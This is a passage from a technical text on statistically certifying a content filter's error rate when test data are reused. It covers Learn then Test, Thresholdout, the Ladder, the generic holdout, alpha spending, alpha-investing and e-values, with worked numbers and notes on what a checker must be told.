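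Reusing one calibration set for every stage is valid if all the scores are fixed beforehand and only cases strictly below each threshold are used to calibrate the next. Keeping the case exactly at the threshold breaks the guarantee. With 40 calibration cases and two stages that should each pass half the cases, at least 25% of new cases should pass both. Yang and colleagues calculate that keeping the threshold case makes the probability 10 in 41, or 24.4%, because that case helped to set the threshold it then passed. With the strict rule, their formula gives 11 in 41, or 26.8%.

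That shortfall is tiny, but refitting the model on reused cases can reduce coverage much more. The refitted model may have learned those cases and give them unusually good scores. In the worst case, each reused case lowers the effective rank of the threshold by one. Suppose 100 cases reach the second stage, half of them reused and half fresh, and the target is 90%. The usual threshold, the 91st smallest score, has a worst-case coverage of 41 in 51, or about 80%. To guarantee 90%, the provider would have to use the 96th. If all the cases are reused, no finite threshold guarantees the target for every possible refitting.

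### What the checker must be told

To verify a Learn then Test certificate, the checker needs:

- the frozen system and every setting on the list, including those that failed;
- the order, starting points or graph, if the procedure uses one;
- the loss, the target level and the failure probability;
- which data the provider used for training, which for choosing and ordering the list, and which for calibration;
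- evidence that the provider fixed all of this before it saw any calibration results.

With the first four items, the checker can run each setting on the calibration messages, recompute the p-values and repeat the procedure. Because the checker already holds the list of settings, a provider can't drop a failed one without the checker noticing.

Calculation cannot replace the last item. A provider that has seen the results in the table above could declare a list containing only threshold 11, which passes at the full 5% with 37 errors. Fixed-sequence testing is especially vulnerable, because anyone who knows the results can write an order that begins with a setting that passed. Without proof of when the provider chose the order, the method offers no more protection than testing every setting uncorrected. Bonferroni is stricter on honest providers, but under it a late list does less harm if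 it still includes everything the provider tried. Preregistration, discussed later, can establish when the provider chose the list and its order.

The same evidence is needed to detect whether settings were added to the list after testing began. Suppose the provider tests 20 settings with the Bonferroni limit of 31 errors, none pass, and it then tests 20 more with the same limit. If the settings are independent and all have true error rates just over the 5% target, the chance of a false certificate rises from 4.3% to 8.4%. After five such lists, it is about 20%.

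Correcting the second list for all 40 settings is not enough either, because the first list already used the whole 5% failure probability. The limit for the new settings would be 29 errors, but the provider would already have accepted any of the first 20 settings with up to 31. The chance of a false certificate in this example is 5.7%, and the general bound is $0.05+0.025=7.5\%$.

These figures assume that the provider chose the added settings without using the first results. If it designs them in response to the errors it saw, they are adaptive queries and can weaken the guarantee far more. A provider that expects to need a second attempt can reserve part of $\delta$ for it from the start. Giving each list of 20 settings half of the 5% lowers the limit to 29 errors for both lists, and the second list remains valid as long as the provider wrote it down before the first test.

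## The reusable holdout: limiting what each answer reveals

Learn then Test suits a provider that can list its settings before testing any of them. A provider that designs each new filter in response to the last score cannot do this, and exact scores let it fit the holdout set closely within a few dozen queries. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem by placing an algorithm between the provider and the holdout set. The provider may ask about any filter at any time, but only the algorithm reads the holdout set, and its answers barely depend on any single record.

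### Differential privacy and overfitting

The algorithm relies on differential privacy, a limit on how much changing one record can alter the probability of any output. Computer scientists developed it to publish statistics about groups of people without exposing any individual. A randomised procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for any two data sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and any set of outputs $E$,

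$$P(M(S)\in E)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(S')\in E)+\kappa.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, and $\kappa$ is tiny or zero. (Papers usually write $\delta$ for $\kappa$, but here $\delta$ is the failure probability of a certificate.)

The simplest private procedure adds random noise to an average. Replacing one of 1,000 messages changes a filter's error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the procedure adds Laplace noise, with density proportional to $e^{-|x|/b}$ and a scale $b$ of one percentage point, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. This means that replacing one message makes no answer more than about 10.5% more probable.

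Dwork and colleagues had already linked this property to overfitting in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). Suppose a private procedure looks at the 1,000 messages and picks a filter. Now swap one of these messages for a fresh one from the same population. The choice of filter hardly changes, because the two samples differ in only one record, but the fresh message is now inside the sample and the old one is outside it. Since both come from the same population, the chosen filter must err about as often on messages inside the sample as on messages outside it. With $\kappa=0$, this gives

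$$E[R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,E[\hat R].$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the chosen filters have an average risk of 6%, their average error rate on the sample must be at least 5.4%. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) attributes this observation to Frank McSherry. This result limits only the average bias, but a certificate needs a bound that holds with high probability, which takes a longer proof.

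Two further properties make differential privacy useful against adaptive queries. The first is that it survives adaptive composition. The probability of a whole series of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer given the earlier ones. If changing one record multiplies each factor by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, it multiplies the product of $m$ factors by at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$, even if the provider used every answer to choose the next query. A finer calculation replaces $m\varepsilon$ with

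$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2m\ln(1/\kappa)}+m\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

For 100 answers with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 each and a $\kappa$ of one in a million, the simple sum is 1 and the finer bound is 0.54. For 10,000 such answers, the simple sum is 100 and the finer bound is 6.3.

The other property is that anything the provider computes from private answers is also private, provided it has no other access to the holdout set. This covers majority votes, retraining and any method an automated research agent might devise, so nobody has to model how the provider makes decisions.

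### Thresholdout step by step

Thresholdout is Dwork and colleagues' main algorithm for reusing a holdout set. It takes a training set, a holdout set, a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. For a content filter, it works as follows:

1. Before the first query, draw Laplace noise with scale $2\sigma$ and add it to $T$.
2. When a query arrives, refuse to answer if the budget is used up.
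3. Otherwise, compute the filter's error rates on the training set and on the holdout set.
4. Draw more noise, with scale $4\sigma$, and add it to the threshold for this query only.
5. If the gap between the two error rates is no larger than this noisy threshold, answer with the training error rate and leave the budget alone.
6. If the gap is larger, answer with the holdout error rate plus noise of scale $\sigma$. Take one from the budget and replace the noise from step 1 with a new draw.

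The answer in step 5 reveals very little, because it is the training error rate, which the provider could have computed itself. The provider learns only that the holdout error rate is roughly the same. The noise in the threshold hides exactly how far apart the two rates must be before the answer switches. Without that noise, a provider could adjust a filter until the answer switched and work out the holdout error rate from that point.

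Suppose the threshold is two points, the noise scale is 0.2 points and the budget is 2. With some plausible draws of noise, five queries might go like this:

| Filter | Training error | Holdout error | Gap | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1% | 4.6% | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.1% | 2 |
| B | 1.0% | 5.8% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 5.5% | 1 |
| C | 3.9% | 4.9% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.9% | 1 |
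| D | 2.0% | 5.2% | 3.2 | 0.9 | 5.3% | 0 |
| E | 3.5% | 3.8% | | | None | 0 |

Filters B and D overfit the training data, and each triggers an alarm that uses up part of the budget. The provider learns that each filter's low training error is misleading, but gets only a noisy estimate of its holdout error. The answer for filter C is one point below its holdout error. This gap is within the tolerance that Thresholdout guarantees, and a certificate has to allow for that tolerance.

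The method also blocks the majority vote of coin tosses. A classifier that decides at random scores about 50% on a large training set. If its holdout score is 51%, Thresholdout will usually answer with the training score, so the provider can't tell whether to keep or reverse the classifier. With 1,000 holdout messages, about a fifth of random classifiers will score more than two points away from 50%, so a budget of 2 would run out after about ten classifiers.

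Dwork and colleagues prove that Thresholdout has an $\varepsilon$ of at most $2B/(\sigma n)$ for $n$ holdout records. This bound depends on the number of alarms the budget allows, not the number of queries, so a provider whose filters rarely overfit the training data can make a great many queries. In the example above, though, $\varepsilon$ is 2 and $e^2$ is about 7.4, which is weak protection even with only two alarms.

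The training set only supplies a first guess at each error rate, which could come from any other source. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version that raises an alarm only when the error rate on the holdout set looks higher than the guess. This version suits certificates because a checker has no reason to object if the true error rate is lower than the stated one.

### The experiment on data with no signal

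Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data whose labels were unrelated to the variables. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 variables drawn from a normal distribution and a label decided by a coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

Their simulated analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded one standard deviation in each. It then let the kept variables with the strongest training correlations vote on each label. This is a fairly ordinary way to build a classifier, but it uses the holdout set once for each variable and again to score the result.

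With 500 variables, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63% on both the training set and the ordinary holdout set. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. About 5% of useless variables, or 500 of the 10,000, pass both checks by luck. Each has a correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels, and a vote of 500 such variables is right on about 63% of the holdout records. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation or bootstrapping would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the variables and to judge the classifier.

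They then repeated the experiment with Thresholdout and a threshold of 0.04. A useless variable's correlation varies by only about 0.01 in each set, so the correlations in the two sets seldom differed by more than the threshold, and the analyst learned almost nothing about which variables happened to do well on the holdout set. The resulting classifier did essentially no better than chance on either the holdout set or fresh data. When training and holdout accuracy were within 0.04 of each other, the accuracy that Thresholdout reported could still be off by up to that amount. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables had a weak real relationship with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

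The experiment shows that the method can work, but it doesn't test the theorem, because Dwork and colleagues used Gaussian instead of Laplace noise and settings lower than the proof requires. For a threshold of 0.04 and about 10,000 queries, the theorem's formula requires roughly 7.3 million holdout records, even with a budget of one alarm.

### How many queries a holdout set can answer

Theorists usually ask how the number of queries can grow with the number of records if every answer must stay within a fixed distance of the truth. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, set out the main results. Leaving out constants, the largest error over $k$ queries on $n$ records is:

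| Queries and answers | Largest error | Queries possible at a fixed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Queries fixed in advance, ordinary averages | $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ | Exponential in $n$ |
| Adaptive queries, ordinary averages | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | Proportional to $n$ |
| Adaptive queries, averages with Gaussian noise | $k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ | Proportional to $n^2$ |
| Adaptive queries in at most $r$ rounds, with a method chosen for that $r$ | $r\sqrt{\log k}/\sqrt n$ | Exponential in $n$, for a fixed $r$ |

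Ten times as many records therefore support about ten times as many adaptive queries when the answers are ordinary averages, and about a hundred times as many when noise is added to those averages.

The last row concerns analyses in which most queries do not depend on each other. The majority vote of 1,000 random classifiers has only two rounds, because the provider could submit the 1,000 together and then the vote. Splitting the data in two and using one half for each round is enough to prevent the vote from getting an inflated score. In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, with 400 correlations followed by one query that used them all, data splitting gave the smallest error. When each of 400 queries depended on the earlier ones, Gaussian noise lowered the error. They also built AdaptFun, which reads an analysis program and calculates an upper limit on its rounds before the program runs.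 A checker could use this limit if the provider's search is a fixed program, but not if a research agent writes new code after every score, because there is then no complete program to analyze in advance.

The quadratic limit appears to be a real barrier. Hardt and Ullman's *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) and Steinke and Ullman's *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) proved that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ adaptive queries in the worst case. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and an adversary who knows the true population. Some algorithms can answer exponentially many adaptive queries, but they take far too long to run.

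These limits also assume independent records. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, studied correlated data and allowed only queries whose sample averages would be close to the truth if chosen in advance. They proved that adding noise from a fixed distribution then supports only about $n$ adaptive queries instead of $n^2$. Their proof uses a sample of a few distinct records, each repeated many times. Working on one record at a time, the attacker assigns random values to the candidates and keeps a running score for each until the one in the sample stands out. Once the attacker knows the sample, it can write a query that is 1 on those records and 0 on all others.

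The content filter could have this problem if its 1,000 messages came from a few dozen conversations or included many near-copies of the same spam. Rapoport and colleagues leave open whether methods other than adding noise could do better.

### Why the guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes

A method that allows $n^2$ queries sounds generous for 1,000 messages, but the constants missing from the table are large. Thresholdout's theorem promises that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every answer to $m$ queries is within $\tau$ of the truth until the budget of $B$ alarms runs out. One sufficient sample size in the theorem works out at

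$$n\ge\frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\delta)}{\tau^2}.$$

For 100 queries, ten alarms, a tolerance of one point and a failure probability of 5%, this is about 1.4 billion messages. By Hoeffding's inequality, a provider that collected a fresh holdout set for each query would need about 4.1 million in total, less than 1/300 as many. With 1,000 messages, the guaranteed tolerance exceeds 100 percentage points even for a single alarm, so the theorem provides no useful bound.

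Dwork and colleagues give a second formula that grows with $\sqrt B$ instead of $B$, but in this example it requires less data than the first only if the budget exceeds about 24,000 alarms. The theorem has to hold for every population and every strategy, and its proof adds up several worst cases unlikely to occur together. Real answers may therefore be far more accurate than it guarantees, as in the experiment, but only proven accuracy can support a certificate.

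Later work reduced the constants in these bounds. Jung and colleagues say that earlier bounds improved on using fresh data for each query only when the data set was "enormous", and that this was a major reason the theory had had little effect on practice. Their own bound does so with much smaller data sets, though their comparison uses a tolerance of ten percentage points, twice the content filter's error limit.

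*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives an explicit confidence width for Thresholdout's answers. The width is at least $T/\sqrt\delta$, which is 8.9 points when the threshold is two points and the failure probability is 5%. According to Jung and colleagues, the paper also gives a way to check confidence intervals that an analyst has guessed, which are often far narrower than the theoretical ones.

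*A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) criticizes Thresholdout for requiring its user to fix the number of queries and the budget in advance. Its alternative, RADABOUND, keeps testing until the queries so far are too varied for the holdout set to support. The paper reports that 4,000 records are enough for a problem on which Thresholdout's theorem requires many more.

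### Answering only when a filter improves

Some methods need less data because they answer a narrower question. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for competition leaderboards, where people mainly want to know the best score so far. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best.

Suppose the margin is one point and the best error rate so far is 6%. A filter with 5.4% errors on the holdout set gets the answer "6%". One with 4.8% beats the record by more than a point, so the Ladder rounds its score to 5%. A third filter with 4.3% also gets "5%", because it improves on the new record by less than a point.

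To prove that the Ladder works, Blum and Hardt count the possible series of answers. With a margin of $\eta$, the record can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, so a series is determined by which submissions improved the record and to what score. There are few enough of these series for a union bound over every filter the provider might submit. The error grows as $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so it depends only logarithmically on the number of submissions $k$. The hardness results do not apply because the Ladder does not estimate the error rate of every submission.

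In Blum and Hardt's experiments, a simulated attack soon made an ordinary leaderboard inaccurate but biased the Ladder only slightly. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly. The proven bound is again much weaker than the observed performance. For 100 submissions and a failure probability of 5%, their formula gives a tolerance of about 33 points with 1,000 messages and about 3.3 points with a million. A provider can get a smaller tolerance by setting a low limit on the number of improvements, as in the one-bit feedback for research agents described earlier.

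The Ladder also depends on knowing who makes each submission. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of records needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, so a provider with ten accounts would need about ten times as many messages for the same accuracy. Blum and Hardt suggest avoiding this problem by running one copy of the Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard rather than one for each team.

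This protection can weaken when submissions are judged on several criteria, such as tasks or languages. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi prove that if the number of criteria is fixed, the test set needs to grow only with $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. If users may weight the criteria as they wish and the number of criteria also grows like $\log k$, the test set has to grow with $\sqrt k$, as it does for general adaptive queries. This holds even if the leaderboard shows only an approximate winner and no scores. They extend the Ladder to multiple criteria with a private algorithm that keeps a new result only if it clearly improves the best score under some permitted weighting.

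They also attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router that sent each prompt to one of two existing models according to a random rule. The attacker then combined the more promising routers by majority vote. If the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score, the final router ranked first on the reused data in 48.5% of trials. If it published the task scores of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks, the rate was 95.2%. No final router ranked first on the held-out data. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development would have the same effect. By the same reasoning, publishing the content filter's error rates by language or message type uses up a holdout set faster than publishing one overall rate.

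### Answering only pass or fail

A provider seeking a certificate needs even less information from the holdout set than a competitor on a leaderboard does. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, propose that the set should return only "pass" or "fail", with no error count or p-value. If the provider stops at the first pass, an ordinary Bonferroni correction for the maximum number of attempts allowed is enough, even though the provider designs each filter after seeing the earlier results.

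This works because every answer before the first pass is "fail". A provider could in principle list in advance the filters it would try if every earlier one failed. That list would not depend on the holdout set, and the provider's real attempts follow it until one passes. The method saves the provider from writing the list, which could take months.

With 1,000 messages and at most 100 attempts, each filter can make up to 28 errors and still pass, the same limit as for 100 filters listed in advance. A filter with a true error rate of 2% passes about 97% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% passes about 40% of the time. The majority vote fails here because a random classifier gets the answer "fail" whether it scores 49% or 51%. Thresholdout's theorem gives no useful guarantee at this sample size.

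The test must be stricter if the provider wants to continue after a pass, because the timing of a pass reveals information about the holdout set. For up to $s$ attempts and $k$ passes, each tested at a level of $p$, the probability of any false pass is at most $s^k p$. With 100 attempts and two passes, the error limit falls from 28 to 22. SparseValidate, another algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, uses the same counting argument for the opposite case, in which most queries pass a check and only a few failures use up the budget.

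In practice, a provider that runs the test itself will see the error count, even if it intends to record only "fail". If it knows that one filter made 29 errors and another 60, it will develop the first, and the proof no longer applies. Someone else therefore has to hold the messages and run the test. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that scientific journals could do this for researchers, and a checker could do the same for a provider.

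### From an accurate answer to a certified bound

If a method guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that every answer $a_i$ is within $\tau$ of the true risk $R_i$, then with at least that probability $R_i\le a_i+\tau$ for every $i$. The provider can therefore choose any filter, for any reason, and certify that its risk is at most the answer plus the tolerance $\tau$. To certify a risk of at most 5% with a tolerance of one percentage point, the provider needs an answer of 4% or less. If the tolerance is above five points, it can't certify 5% even with an answer of zero.

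The tolerance has to cover both the gap between the answer and the holdout average and the gap between the holdout average and the true risk. Jung and colleagues combine the two by imagining that, after all the answers are released, someone replaces the holdout set with a random draw from the sets that could have led to the same answers, weighted by their probability. The answers don't distinguish the new set from the old one, so they must be equally accurate for both, and therefore close to the average over all such sets. Privacy keeps this average close to the true risk, because private answers reveal little about which records were in the set.

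For an error rate and Laplace noise, the argument gives a simple one-sided bound. Let $\beta$ be the probability that any answer falls below its holdout average by more than $s$. Then for any $c>0$, with probability at least $1-\beta/c$,

$$R_i\le e^{\varepsilon}(a_i+s+c)\quad\text{for every query } i.$$

Suppose the provider has 100,000 messages, asks ten adaptive questions and receives each holdout error rate with Laplace noise of scale 0.05 points added. The total $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. With $c$ at 0.1 points and a failure probability of 5%, $s$ is 0.58 points, so the provider can certify 5% if the answer is at most 3.4%. If it split the messages into ten sets of 10,000 and used one for each question, the exact binomial method would let it certify 5% with an observed error rate of up to about 4.4%. For ten questions, splitting is clearly better, and it needs no noise or privacy argument.

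A more practical arrangement is to use the reusable holdout during development and certify the final filter on untouched data. Nakkiran and Błasiok, as well as Dwork and colleagues, suggest keeping a separate set for the final figures. A provider with 2,000 messages could put 1,000 behind Thresholdout and keep 1,000 for one exact test with the usual limit of 38 errors. Any weakness in Thresholdout's guarantee might then lead the provider to a worse filter, but it wouldn't make the certificate false. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is stricter. It requires a fresh audit sample for each update an agent proposes for itself, collected only after the update is frozen, and applies a union bound over all the updates.

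### What the checker must be told

If a certificate rests on answers from a reused holdout set, the checker first needs to know that the provider never saw the set. Hiding only the labels is not enough for Thresholdout, because its proof requires that the provider learn about the holdout records only through the algorithm. A public benchmark is a poor choice because a language model may have been trained on it.

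The guarantee also requires that every query went through the algorithm. If one engineer runs a filter directly on the holdout set to see the exact score, the guarantee no longer holds for any later answer. The provider can declare that this did not happen, but proving it requires the kind of test record discussed later.

To calculate what the method guarantees, the checker needs the threshold, noise scale, tolerance and maximum number of queries, all fixed in advance. It also needs to know where the random numbers came from, because a provider that can predict the noise can subtract it, and one that can repeat a query 100 times with new noise can average the answers and cut the noise to a tenth. The random source should therefore be outside the provider's control and secret while queries continue. If the source's owner reveals the random numbers afterwards, the checker can rerun the whole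 series and compare the answers, but the holdout set is then no longer safe to reuse. The Ladder and the generic holdout add no noise, so a checker can rerun them without random numbers.

Finally, the checker needs the budget and the number of overfitting alarms. A provider that used up a budget of ten alarms and restarted Thresholdout on the same messages has had a total budget of twenty, which doubles $\varepsilon$. If there were no alarms, every answer was a training error rate that matched the holdout error rate only to within the noisy threshold.

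## Error budgets for tests that arrive one after another

A provider that releases a new version of its content filter every few months can't say at the start how many versions there will be. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, study this problem for medical software. Four of the paper's six authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which wants to let manufacturers update their algorithms without losing control of safety. A Bonferroni correction divides the failure probability by the number of tests, so it can't be applied when that number is unknown. Sequential methods instead treat the failure probability as a budget and allocate part of it to each test as the test arrives.

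### Alpha spending

The simplest method is alpha spending, where "alpha" is the failure probability, written $\delta$ here. Before the first test, the provider fixes weights $q_1,q_2,\dots$ that sum to at most 1, then tests version $j$ at level $\delta_j=q_j\delta$. By the union bound, the chance of ever issuing a false certificate is at most $\delta$, no matter how many versions are tested.

Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, describe weights that halve each time: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Opoku and Banahene use weights of $6/(\pi^2j^2)$, which shrink more slowly. If each version of the content filter is tested on 1,000 fresh messages, with a total failure probability of 5%, the most errors that still pass are:

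| Version | Halving weights | Weights of $6/(\pi^2j^2)$ | Equal weights for 20 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| 2 | 34 | 33 | 31 |
| 5 | 30 | 29 | 31 |
| 10 | 24 | 27 | 31 |
| 20 | 17 | 25 | 31 |
| 100 | None can pass | 21 | No budget left |

With halving weights, even a filter that makes no errors fails from the 70th version onwards.

Dubey and Huo let the provider use earlier results to decide each certificate's share of the error budget, as long as it sets the share before drawing the new calibration data and the total can never exceed the budget. Every attempt counts against the budget, including certificates that the provider computes and then discards. Otherwise the provider could recalibrate until it liked the result. Dubey and Huo calculate that if 100 independent certificates each have a 5% budget, the chance that at least one is false is 99.4%, compared with about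 4.9% if they share a single 5% budget.

The provider also needs a rule for what counts as a test. Zhao and colleagues found that people exploring data through charts treated even slight visual differences as findings and based their next steps on them. Their software therefore counts every filtered chart as a test unless the user says otherwise. By the same logic, if an engineer looks up the filter's errors by language on the holdout set and then decides what to build, that lookup should count as a test and use part of the error budget.

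Budgets like these shrink until hardly anything can pass. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (Aharoni and Rosset, 2013) describes one way to keep a shared database useful. Each research group that runs a test helps pay for new data, in proportion to its use of the database, so that later tests do not lose power.

### Alpha-investing

Foster and Stine (2008), in *α‐investing*, proposed a budget that can also grow. A failed test reduces it, and a successful one adds a fixed return. If $W_{j-1}$ is the budget before test $j$ and $\omega$ is the return, then

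$$W_j=\begin{cases}W_{j-1}+\omega & \text{if } p_j\le\delta_j,\\[2pt] W_{j-1}-\dfrac{\delta_j}{1-\delta_j} & \text{if } p_j>\delta_j.\end{cases}$$

The provider chooses a rule for setting $\delta_j$ that never lets the budget fall below zero. Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues (2019), in *STAR*, a system for recording tests cryptographically, use

$$\delta_j=\min\left(\delta,\ \frac{(1-\beta)W_{j-1}}{1+(1-\beta)W_{j-1}}\right).$$

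Unless the cap of $\delta$ applies, a failure leaves exactly the fraction $\beta$ of the budget. Their example has three tests, an initial budget of 0.05, a return of 0.0125 and a $\beta$ of 0.25:

| Test | p-value | Budget before | Threshold $\delta_j$ | Result | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0012 | 0.0500 | 0.0361 | Pass | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.2331 | 0.0625 | 0.0448 | Fail | 0.0156 |
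| 3 | 0.0049 | 0.0156 | 0.0116 | Pass | 0.0281 |

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues give the last two budgets as about 0.01 and 0.022, which is too imprecise for someone checking the calculations. A budget of 0.01 would give the third test a threshold of 0.0074 instead of 0.0116.

If the provider hides the failed second test, the checker will think the third test started with a budget of 0.0625 and will compute a threshold of 0.0448. The actual third p-value, 0.0049, passes either way, but a p-value of 0.02 would wrongly pass. After that wrong pass, the checker would allow the next test a threshold of 0.05, when the true history allows only 0.0029. Reporting the failed test last instead of second has the same effect on the third test, so the checker needs the order of the tests as well as the full list.

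### What alpha-investing controls

Alpha spending controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false certificate. Alpha-investing controls something weaker. Let $R$ be the number of certificates issued and $V$ the number of those that are false. The false discovery rate is the expected value of $V/R$, counted as zero when there are no certificates. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues say that their procedure bounds this rate, but Foster and Stine's proof is for the marginal false discovery rate,

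$$\mathrm{mFDR}=\frac{E[V]}{E[R]+\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant, often 1 or $1-\delta$. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) points out that there is no general guarantee for the ordinary rate.

The expected share of false certificates and the marginal rate can differ greatly. Suppose a provider has an even chance of issuing either one false certificate or 99 true ones. The expected share of false certificates is 50%. But the expected number of false certificates is 0.5 and the expected total is 50, so the marginal rate, which is the ratio of the two, is 1%. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) states that the marginal rate is not directly related to any quantity in a single sequence of tests, which is all a checker ever sees.

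Aharoni and Rosset's proof shows how a budget can grow without breaking the promise. It follows the quantity $A=W_0+\omega R-V-W$, which starts at zero. A pass adds $\omega$ to both $\omega R$ and $W$, so the return cancels out. If a version's true error rate is too high and it passes with probability $r$ given the past, $A$ changes on average by

$$(1-r)\frac{\delta_j}{1-\delta_j}-r,$$

which is not negative as long as $r\le\delta_j$. If the version is acceptable, $A$ cannot fall at all. Its expected value therefore stays at or above zero, and since $W$ is never negative,

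$$E[V]\le W_0+\omega\,E[R].$$

With the numbers from the example, a provider that issues 100 certificates on average will issue at most 1.3 false ones on average.

The promise about averages gives little assurance about any particular certificate. Suppose a provider submits 100 versions with a true error rate of 1%, all of which pass, and so builds up a budget of 1.3. That is enough to test 20 versions that are just over the 5% limit at the full 5% level, with up to 38 errors allowed each time. If their error counts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is again 59%. The promise still holds, because fewer than one false certificate is expected alongside the 100 true ones. But any certificate issued to those last 20 versions is false, and the 100 true certificates don't protect a customer who relies on it.

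If every version a provider submits is over the limit, the same inequality limits the chance of any false certificate to about 5.1%. The protection is weakest for a provider with a good record. A regulator that handles hundreds of minor updates and can withdraw the bad ones might accept weaker protection, but a customer buying one filter needs family-wise control.

### Validity given the past

The proof requires that each unacceptable version have at most a $\delta_j$ chance of passing, *given the earlier results*. Aharoni and Rosset assume this explicitly, and Zhao and colleagues meet the condition by assuming that all the tests are independent. Testing each version on fresh messages is enough to guarantee it. The provider may design version 7 using everything it learned from versions 1 to 6, as long as it freezes version 7 before anyone draws the messages that will test it.

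Reusing the same messages can break the condition even if nobody adapts anything. Suppose a provider submits a filter with an error rate just over the 5% limit 100 times, with cosmetic changes, under the investment rule above. In 3.1% of samples, the filter makes at most 37 errors and so passes the first threshold. It then also passes the other 99 times and earns a return each time. The average number of false certificates is therefore about 3.1, although the inequality allows only 0.05. Alpha spending remains valid under this dependence because the union bound holds for any fixed list of versions, however similar.

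An error budget does not protect against adaptive reuse of test data, even when every test is counted. In the earlier example, a provider fits the holdout set using random mixtures of two filters with true error rates of 6%. Suppose the provider declares 201 tests with equal shares of the 5%, which sets the limit at 27 errors. It submits 200 mixtures, all of which fail, and a public record lists every error count. It then reverses the worse mixtures and submits their majority vote. This version makes only about 23 errors on average on the same 1,000 messages, so it will usually pass, but its true error rate is still 6%. The provider disclosed every test, counted it against the budget and calculated its p-value correctly, but the last p-value is invalid because the provider used the earlier error counts to build the filter.

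Feng and colleagues deal with this by releasing only one bit per test, approved or not approved. Version 2 can then depend on the past in only two ways, version 3 in four ways, and so on. Over $T$ versions there are $2^T-1$ possible tests, and a correction for all of them controls the family-wise error rate whichever path the provider takes. For ten versions this means dividing by 1,023, so the filter may make at most 24 errors on 1,000 messages, compared with 32 for ten versions fixed in advance. (The generic holdout avoids most of this cost by stopping at the first pass.)

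Feng and colleagues use the graph-based procedures described earlier to recover some of the lost power. The developer gives more of the budget to the histories it thinks likely, and when a version is approved, its share goes to the versions that follow it. A developer certain that every version will be approved can put the whole budget on that one history, and each version may then make up to 38 errors until a version fails. Feng and colleagues also use the similarity between successive versions. In one procedure, the developer declares in advance how it would update the model if it ignored the test results, and the closer its real updates stay to that plan, the less strict the correction is. In their experiments, these procedures kept the error rate under control and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

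### E-values and the freedom to stop

An ordinary p-value also requires the provider to fix the sample size in advance, but an e-value does not. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so by Markov's inequality it then reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. At a failure probability of 5%, the provider needs an e-value of at least 20 to reject the null hypothesis.

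One way to build an e-value is to bet against the null hypothesis. The provider starts with a capital of 1 and, before seeing each label, stakes some of it on the filter being right. If $L_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the capital after $n$ messages is

$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+s_i(0.05-L_i)\big),$$

where the stake $s_i$ lies between 0 and $1/0.95$. If the true error rate is 5% or more, no way of choosing the stakes makes the capital grow on average. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) calls such a sequence an e-process if its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time. Ville's inequality then says that the probability of *ever* reaching $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The provider can check the capital after every message and stop when it reaches 20.

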